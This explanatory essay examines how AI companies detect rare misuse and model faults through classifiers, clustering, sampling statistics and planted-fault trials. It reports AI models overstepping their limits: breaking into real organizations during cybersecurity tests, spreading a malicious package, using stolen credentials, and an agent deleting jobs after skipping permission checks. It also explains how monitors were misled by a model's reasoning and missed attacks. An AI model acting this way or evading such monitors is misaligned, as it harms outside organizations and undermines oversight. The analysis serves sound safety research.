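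The classifier's main problem is the time people need to check its flags. At five minutes each, 1,009 flags would take about 84 hours. If a second classifier rechecked them and kept 90% of the true cases and 1% of the false alarms, about eight true cases and ten false alarms would remain. A person could read those in an hour and a half. But this calculation assumes the two classifiers make different mistakes.

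Anthropic monitors its internal use of Claude in a similar way. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, a second stage removes false positives and leaves about 50 agent sessions a week for researchers to check by hand.

### Looking for outliers and small, dense groups

Supporters of open-ended search can reply that k-means is the wrong tool for rare cases. *Outlier detection* finds items that are unlike the others. A simple version scores each summary by its distance from, say, its twentieth-nearest neighbor. Summaries of common requests score low because they have many close neighbors, while very unusual ones score high.

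Whether a small group of strange requests stands out depends on which neighbor the distance is measured to. If ten people make the same strange request, each summary has nine close neighbors, so the distance to the fifth-nearest is small and the requests look ordinary. The distance to the twentieth-nearest is large because that neighbor lies outside the group. An analyst therefore has to choose a neighbor outside the group without knowing how large the group is.

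If the company reviews the 1,000 highest-scoring conversations out of 1,000,000, and all ten cases are among them, precision is 1%. That is about as good as the classifier in the table, and nobody had to define the harm in advance. But reviewers would have to recognize the harm without being told what it was. Most of the other 990 would probably be harmless oddities, such as a message in an invented language or a garbled file pasted in by accident.

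A severe case may not look unusual. If someone disguises a question about a chemical weapon as homework, its summary may closely resemble thousands of summaries of real homework questions. Outlier detection would then give it a low score, because the score measures how unusual a text is, not how dangerous it is.

*Density-based clustering*, used by algorithms such as HDBSCAN, groups crowded points and labels isolated ones as noise. The analyst sets a minimum cluster size instead of choosing the number of clusters in advance. With a minimum of five, ten similar conversations could form their own cluster. The same setting would also allow many small clusters of harmless conversations, and a single case would still be labeled as noise.

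Clustering works best when there are gaps between groups, but conversations mostly lack such gaps. Tamkin and colleagues did not publish a comparison of clustering methods on rare cases.

The main test of the whole Clio system didn't measure performance on rare cases. Clio sorted 19,476 invented conversations into 20 known categories with 94% accuracy, and 19,488 conversations on concerning subjects into 18 categories with 84% accuracy. The categories averaged about 1,000 conversations each. A better test for rare cases would hide ten similar conversations among a million others and check whether analysts noticed them.

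### How large a sample has to be

Neither method can find a case that isn't in the sample. If a behavior occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that a random sample of n conversations contains at least one case is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behavior occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 63% chance of containing at least one case, and a sample of 300,000 has a 95% chance. Clustering needs several cases to form a group. A sample of 1,000,000 would contain ten cases on average, but has only about a 54% chance of containing ten or more.

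The same formula shows how much a company can conclude from finding nothing. If the rate is p, the chance of finding no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A company that finds no cases in n conversations can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than about:

3 ÷ n

After finding no cases in 300,000 conversations, the company can rule out rates above about one in 100,000. If the service handles 100 million conversations a month, there could still be up to about 1,000 cases a month, which is not very reassuring when the cases are weapons requests.

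The 3 ÷ n rule also holds only if the search detects every case in the sample. If it detects a fraction r of them (its recall), the limit becomes 3 ÷ (r × n). When a search finds nothing in 300,000 conversations, the limit on the rate is about one in 90,000 at 90% recall, but one in 1,000 at 1% recall. OpenAI's threshold of about 0.003% for new misbehavior depends on its audit's recall in the same way.

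A classifier that isn't running has zero recall, so finding no cases puts no upper limit on how often they occur. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on about 133 million exchanges between Claude and outside contractors who were giving feedback on it. ai.rud.is reports that there were roughly 50,000 contractors, vetted only by the companies that supplied them. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they flagged.

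Anthropic later ran a classifier over the conversations it had kept. Apart from authorized red-teaming, the classifier flagged 62 conversations, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. Anthropic also argued that serious help with a weapon would take weeks of repeated conversations, which would give a working classifier many chances to detect it. A classifier that caught each dangerous exchange only 30% of the time would have a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten such exchanges, if its misses were independent.

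Anthropic could have noticed the gap from the lack of false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.05% of exchanges would have raised about 66,500 false alarms in 133 million, so zero should have looked suspicious. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company as seeing an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

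### Two searches for Claude's break-ins

In July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records of cybersecurity tests for a rare and severe failure. In these tests, called *capture the flag*, Claude had to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to start checking two days later whether anything similar had happened in its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, across three incidents, in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems. Anthropic reached two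 of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the unauthorized access.

In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Claude used credentials stolen from one of them to get into a security company's database. In the sixth, an unreleased research model's practice target shut down, and the model then broke into an unrelated organization's system.

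Anthropic's first search, which used an AI agent to save time, missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while gathering records for METR's planned independent investigation. These runs included a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organization's system. The model had first tried to abandon the test, but another configuration mistake prevented it from doing so.

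Anthropic then searched far more widely, in two stages:

1. The company gathered about 481 million records, including other tests, training sessions and the logs of agents working for other agents. Software searched these for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and kept 9.2 million.
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million records.

The second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The first stage reduced the number of records by a factor of about 52. If Claude wrongly flagged 0.1% of what it read, it would have raised about 481,000 false alarms when reviewing everything, compared with about 9,200 for the smaller set.

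The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging but only weak evidence about its recall. A search with only a 47% chance of finding any given incident would still find all four about 5% of the time. The incidents were also similar, since the same outside partner had built all the tests, and the search might do less well on a break-in that looked different.

This search used a predefined category. Staff already knew they were looking for unauthorized internet access, and the first stage could find only records with visible signs of it. The method would also be harder to use on customers' conversations. A public web address is suspicious in a test that should have no internet access, but people often ask Claude to visit websites.

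Clustering by topic would probably have missed these incidents, because a summary like "Tries to break into a company's web application to find the flag" describes both the exercise and the real attack. A facet about unusual actions might have worked better, because Mythos 5 spent hours looking for email providers, a phone number and cryptocurrency. But these would still have been only a few runs among 141,006.

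Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they happened, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. ai.rud.is reports that the incidents behind Anthropic's higher rating for misalignment risk all occurred in a type of traffic that one of its monitors sampled at a rate of 0.2%.

How bad that is depends on whether the company samples whole runs or single actions. Each run has a 0.2% chance of review if it samples whole runs, but a long run is much more likely to be reviewed at least in part if it samples actions. Mythos 5 took about 1,880 actions, so a 0.2% sample of actions would have had about a 98% chance of including at least one of them. The monitor would still have had to recognize that something was wrong.

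### A monitor misled by Claude's reasoning

Anthropic tested whether its newer monitoring would have caught the first three incidents. A prompted Claude Opus 4.8 read the records afterward, including Claude's private reasoning, and a second stage filtered what it flagged.

The monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5's reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated, and the monitor treated the attack as a permitted exercise. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. That would raise the chance of at least one flag in a 0.2% sample from roughly 4% to 85%, assuming the actions are independent.

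Removing the reasoning would not help in every case. The monitor flagged the research model's break-in only because the model eventually noticed the harm and described it in its reasoning. The actions and results alone did not trigger a flag, perhaps because they didn't make the harm clear. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real, and the monitor flagged about half of the model's actions during the attack.

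A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and investigate whenever either version raised a flag. That would have caught all three incidents but would cost almost twice as much. If each version had a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the combined rate would be between 0.1% and 0.2%.

Context also affected how Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each of the run's results in isolation, and they judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment for only about 1%. A monitor might therefore do better by judging some evidence piece by piece, though it would then miss harms that show up only in a long sequence.

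People can make the same mistake. In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures, partly because Claude kept writing that the internet was simulated. The company later said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of its monitors' warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

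This problem affects any method in which a model reads transcripts. If Clio's summarizer repeated as fact the claim that a break-in was an exercise, Clio would group the conversation with harmless exercises. Hierarchical summarization could carry the same mistake from the summary of one interaction into the report on a whole account. An AI judge might also accept a user's claim to be a security tester. In an agent session, the monitor can at least compare such claims with the results of the agent's actions, but an ordinary chat may contain nothing to check them against.

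Claude Fable 5's stricter cybersecurity classifiers would have stopped all three incidents, but they did not separate real attacks from practice. They would have stepped in within the first 7,000 tokens, before any real attack had begun, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in cybersecurity tests because they flag too much. Another classifier, designed to block dangerous actions by Claude Code, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. That classifier's instructions allowed intended capture-the-flag activity.

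### Evidence from outside the transcript

Some checks don't depend on what the model writes, including its reasoning. If a test environment should have no internet access, any outside connection is a reason to stop the test. PyPI's security systems removed Mythos 5's package within an hour. Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment or use unexpected internet access, ends the test and alerts a person. In the company's tests, its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior in these incidents, although Anthropic had built them with such behavior in mind.

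Sometimes people first learn of a severe case from the damage it causes. ai.rud.is describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs, which is how people discovered the problem. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this because no monitor had recorded what it did.

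A company can also create conditions in which a rare behavior becomes common. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. It had removed the usual safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access. In ten of the runs, or about 8%, a model took unauthorized action against real targets. At that rate, a 95% chance of seeing at least one case requires 35 runs, compared with 300,000 conversations when the rate is one in 100,000.

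Testing on a simulated internet is safer. Anthropic built capture-the-flag tests whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, and ran them 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These figures don't show how often such behavior occurs in real use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke it and some models correctly believed they were in a simulation.

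Anthropic now runs these tests as a standard part of its pre-release checks. Before the incidents, it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated.

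## How open the open-ended method is

Analysts who use clustering don't write a list of categories, but someone still chooses the question that the summarizing model answers, the embedding model that turns the answers into numbers, and the number of groups. Supporters of clustering say that analysts don't need to know what they are looking for, but each of these choices can hide a pattern before any analyst looks at the results.

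### One conversation, two questions

In its standard runs, Clio summarizes what the user wanted, and Tamkin and colleagues tell the summarizing model to avoid mentioning the chatbot. Cluster titles must then be phrased as commands, such as "Brainstorm ideas for a birthday party", so they don't describe what Claude did in reply.

The table shows four invented conversations, including the plumber's review, with the answers a model might give to two different questions.

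| Conversation | What task did the user request? | How did the assistant behave? |
|---|---|---|
| Plumber's review that praises prices the user never mentioned | Write a review of a tradesman | Added a fact the user had not supplied |
| Electrician's review based on the user's notes | Write a review of a tradesman | Kept to the user's facts |
| Wedding toast with an invented hobby | Write a wedding toast | Added a fact the user had not supplied |
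| Wedding toast based on the user's notes | Write a wedding toast | Kept to the user's facts |

With two clusters, using the first question groups the plumber's review with the electrician's, while using the second groups it with the toast about the invented hobby. Both groupings are accurate, but an analyst who used only the first question would see two harmless cluster titles, even though half the conversations in each cluster would contain an invented fact.

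Someone would ask the second question only if they suspected that the assistant's behavior was worth describing. Even then, a model's answer could be that the assistant "wrote a short, friendly review", which is true but leaves out the prices. The surest way to catch the prices is to check whether the reply contains facts the user didn't supply, and a predefined classifier could do exactly that. A broader question lets the answers cover more kinds of unexpected behavior, but makes any particular kind less likely to appear.

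### How many groups to make

Researchers also choose the number of clusters. An earlier analysis of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, had sorted 100,000 of them into 20 topics. Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, found 20 too coarse for such varied uses, so they sorted 295,000 conversations into 150 topics. This cut the average topic from 5,000 conversations to about 2,000. They chose the number 150 themselves, based on how much variety they thought the topics should show.

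They had also narrowed the data before clustering it. They kept the 777,000 conversations in English, then removed about 62% of those as probably coming from automated scripts, including any whose opening message appeared more than three times. This suited their aim of studying how people talk to chatbots, but it would also have deleted much of a spam network. And because they clustered only the first 512 characters of each opening message, a conversation that turned strange later would look like an ordinary one.

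Software can choose the number of clusters instead. One common rule uses the *silhouette score*. If a is an item's average distance from the rest of its own group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group, its score is:

(b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

An item with a = 2 and b = 8 scores 0.75. The software tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the one with the highest average score. This method favors compact groups with clear gaps between them, and a new kind of misuse may not form such a group. The analyst no longer picks the number of clusters but still relies on a rule about what makes a good grouping.

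### Two theorems about grouping

Two mathematical results seem to show that no grouping can be free of assumptions. The physicist Satosi Watanabe derived the first, the *ugly duckling theorem*, in 1969. If every possible subset of n different objects counts as a class, there are 2ⁿ classes, and any two objects appear together in exactly 2ⁿ⁻² of them.

Three conversations (the plumber's review, the electrician's review and a recipe) can form eight possible classes, including the empty one. The two reviews appear together in the class containing only the reviews and in the class containing all three conversations. Each review also shares two classes with the recipe. By this count, the reviews are no more like each other than either is like the recipe.

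Any measure of similarity treats some properties as more important than others. In Clio, this weighting depends partly on the question asked about each conversation and partly on the embedding model, which was trained on more than a billion pairs of texts.

Some weightings can still be more useful than others. The theorem gives "the plumber's review and the recipe but nothing else" the same weight as "reviews", and no analyst has a reason to do that. Analysts also don't need to know the answer in advance, because a weighting based on meaning can still group forty fake reviews that nobody expected. The theorem applies equally to classifiers, so it gives no reason to prefer them.

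Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered methods that receive only the distances between items and return a grouping. He listed three properties that such a method might reasonably have:

- *Scale invariance:* multiplying every distance by the same positive number leaves the grouping unchanged.
- *Richness:* every possible grouping is the result for some set of distances.
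- *Consistency:* moving items closer to others in their group, and further from items in other groups, leaves the grouping unchanged.

Kleinberg proved that no method can have all three. *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) points out that the first two, scale invariance and richness, already conflict when there are only two items. Two conversations have only one distance between them, and multiplying can turn it into any other distance. Scale invariance therefore forces the method to always give the same answer, either "together" or "apart", but richness requires both answers to be possible.

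With three or more items, a method can have two of the properties if it gives up the third. K-means with a fixed k gives up richness, because it always returns k groups. If an analyst sets k to 2,000, Clio will produce 2,000 clusters whether or not people are doing 2,000 different things. A cluster is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a distinct behavior.

But the theorem doesn't make clusters meaningless, and the three properties may be too strict. Suppose all the recipes in a cluster move closer together, but the vegan ones move much closer than the rest. A sensible method might now split them off, which would violate consistency. *High-Dimensional Wide Gap k-Means Versus Clustering Axioms* (2022) notes that the contradiction disappears if old groups may split in this way and the method never has to put every item in a group of its own. Kleinberg's theorem also takes the distances as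 given, so it doesn't address which question the summaries should answer.

### Clio's test came with the headings

Experiments can show whether clustering discovers things in practice. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio by writing broad categories by hand, such as financial planning, and having Claude generate narrower subjects and then conversations in 15 languages. Clio was 94% accurate on ordinary subjects, where random guessing would have been right about 5% of the time, and 84% accurate on concerning ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure partly to Claude's evasiveness about concerning subjects and partly to overlapping categories, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

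Clio formed the lowest-level clusters by itself, but the researchers then supplied the correct broad categories, and Clio only had to assign each cluster to the best-fitting one. The 94% figure is good evidence that summarizing and clustering don't badly mix up different subjects, but it isn't evidence that Clio would have come up with the categories itself.

The researchers also ran Clio without the categories, but they judged the results by inspection and gave no overall score. Most of the groups were sensible. For instance, the largest group of conversations about academic cheating had a title about cheating and avoiding detection. But Clio put a significant share of the questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", where few analysts would look for them. Both tests concerned what people asked about, so neither measured whether Clio can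 find faults in the model's behavior.

### Hiding the error types

Petrak, Tran and Gurevych (2025), in *Towards Automated Error Discovery*, came closer to testing discovery. Their system, SEEED, learns from conversations labeled with the chatbot's errors, such as ignoring a request. They left out 25%, 50% or 75% of the error types during training, then measured how often SEEED correctly identified errors of the missing types.

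| Conversations | 25% of types hidden | 50% hidden | 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEDI-Error (synthetic) | 34% | 22% | 26% |
| Soda-Eval (synthetic) | 39% | 30% | 32% |
| ABCEval (people talking to chatbots) | 68% | 62% | 50% |

SEEED did better than random guessing, which was right 6% to 12% of the time, so it learned something that carried over to new kinds of error. GPT-4o scored lower than SEEED in all nine settings, even with definitions of the hidden types in its instructions, though a current model might do much better. On the synthetic conversations, SEEED still got most of the hidden errors wrong. Overlapping labels may explain some of these mistakes. For example, FEDI-Error has separate types for ignoring a request and ignoring an expectation, and both describe a chatbot that fails to do what the user wanted.

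The test was easier than a real search because it relied on two conditions that don't hold in real traffic. SEEED had to be given the total number of error types, including the hidden ones. Every conversation also ended with an error, so the system did not have to detect whether one had occurred.

### Comparing an induced list with an expert one

Pi, Yang and Nguyen (2025), in *LOGOS*, tested a system that starts with a research question but no categories. They used records of teams of AI agents failing at tasks. Six experts had each spent more than 20 hours coding about 200 such records, which produced a list of 17 failures.

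LOGOS has a language model read the records in passages of about 2,000 words and attach 20 short descriptions to each. It clusters the descriptions, merges those that mean the same thing, and repeats the process to get a reusable list. The researchers condensed the final 286 descriptions into 30 groups. In the best configuration, 15 of the 17 expert items (88.2%) matched at least one group, and the average across configurations was 80.4%.

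The two missing items were "conversation reset" and "information withholding", in which an agent fails to pass on something it knows. Reading the records in passages may have made withholding hard to spot. Some records run to more than 70,000 words, and an early omission may not matter until much later.

Eight of the 30 groups matched nothing on the expert list. They included mishandled login credentials, misused software interfaces, missed edge cases and overconfident false statements. Pi and colleagues did not count such extras as mistakes, arguing that they are often new insights. All eight sound plausible, but the researchers did not report how often each failure occurred. They also suggest that an expert category for tool errors could reasonably be split into the credential and interface groups, although they counted both groups as unmatched.

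The matching was also generous. In a second test, on videos of people programming with AI, LOGOS matched all nine expert categories with eight groups, but one category, "Expertise", matched seven of the eight. In a third test, on ten short start-up pitches, LOGOS missed the opening greetings and closing thanks. A model looking for meaningful patterns may skip what seems meaningless, and it could easily have skipped ChatGPT's goblins for the same reason.

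### What people see in a group of errors

Once software has made a group, someone still has to work out what its members have in common. Researchers have studied this step in *slice discovery*, where software groups a model's errors and people try to identify the weakness behind each group.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues recruited 15 computer science students to study a model that detects objects in photographs. Two programs, Domino and PlaneSpot, each produced 20 groups of photographs on which the model did badly. For comparison, the researchers made 20 groups of randomly chosen errors. Each student saw 12 groups of up to 20 photographs and wrote down where the model seemed to fail, for example on broccoli on a pizza.

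The researchers then looked for other photographs that fitted each description. They found enough to test 136 of the 180 descriptions, and counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the object in general.

| Source of the groups | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

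Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. So the programs can help, but even with the better one, more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong.

Descriptions that fitted most of a group's photographs were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted what the student had written, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Students also often disagreed about what a group showed. All three students who saw a group gave the same description for only 25% of the groups, and all three gave different descriptions for 30%.

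A group of errors can suggest a false cause because the software selects only errors. Suppose a model misses 10% of trains, whether or not it is snowing. Out of 1,000 photographs of trains in snow, it misses 100. A program could show a student 20 of those, and the student would naturally blame the snow. The same could happen if a company clusters only conversations that went badly. A large group of failures involving spreadsheets may just mean that many people use spreadsheets, so an analyst should check how often similar conversations go well.

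This was a small study of photographs, and the programs started with a record of which answers were wrong. *HiBug2* (2025) reports finding no standard way to evaluate such tools and notes that people may describe the same group in very different ways. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) reduced the labeling work by asking an annotator whether selected errors belonged together. On several groups, this needed only 2% to 10% of the available labels. But people had defined those groups beforehand, so the test measured how well the method could find them again.

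### Broad questions and several facets

Defenders of clustering can accept all this and still argue that a question is much less restrictive than a list. A model's answers to "What did the assistant do that the user hadn't asked for?" could include invented prices, repeated offers of help or mentions of goblins. SEEED gives this argument some support. Its summarizing model was told to look for signs of an error but received no definitions of error types, and the system still identified many errors of the hidden types.

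A company can also ask several questions about the same conversations. At Clio's 2024 prices, ten questions about 100,000 conversations would cost roughly $490. LOGOS goes further by clustering descriptions instead of whole conversations, so the plumber's review could appear both in a group about tradesmen and in one about invented facts.

People's time is a tighter limit than computing costs. If each question produced 1,000 clusters, ten questions would produce 10,000 titles, which would take almost 28 hours to read at ten seconds each. Someone also has to think of the questions. A model could suggest some, but the search would then depend on the kinds of questions that model tends to suggest.

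These are good reasons to call clustering more open than a classifier, but they don't support the claim that clustering needs no prior idea of what to look for.

### Planting faults the analysts don't know about

To find out how much the questions matter, a company could adapt the blind trial of a new release, this time planting faults in realistic traffic:

1. People who don't know how the analysts work devise 100 patterns. Some are unusual uses, some are faults in the model's replies, and some are harmless habits.
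2. They add each pattern to a separate batch of conversations at a known rate, and leave other batches unchanged.
3. One team of analysts clusters the batches by the user's request. A second team can choose any questions and any number of clusters, but has to record each choice before seeing the results. A third uses only the company's existing classifiers. All three get the same number of hours.
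4. Each team describes in writing anything it finds. A finding counts only if someone else can use the description to pick out the planted conversations in a fresh batch.

The last step guards against the problem Johnson and colleagues found, where a convincing description is wrong. The unchanged batches show how often each team reports a pattern that isn't there.

The trial would need many patterns. Suppose the second team finds 60 of the 100 and the first finds 40. If their results are independent, the standard error of the 20-point difference is:

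√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.07

That is about 7 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. With only ten patterns, the standard error would be about 22 points, and chance could easily produce the same difference.

Each batch would also have to be large. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) tested a method that checks a fixed list of properties, such as the length of a question, to see which ones go with a model's errors. In simulations with 115 to 160 examples, a planted property raised the error rate by 5 to 15 percentage points, and the method confirmed it less than 10% of the time. For the method to confirm it 80% of the time, the property had to raise the error rate by roughly 36 to 47 points. With every real pattern removed, the method still confirmed at least one false pattern in 2.6% to 8.5% of runs. A company that used small batches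 could easily blame clustering for missing patterns that the test had too few examples to confirm.

If the team that clustered by request found faults in the model's replies about as often as the second team, the choice of question would matter much less than the examples here suggest. If the second team found faults only by asking questions that nearly named them, clustering would have little advantage over a classifier. The best result for clustering would be that a broad question, such as "What was unusual about the reply?", exposed many faults that the company's classifiers missed.
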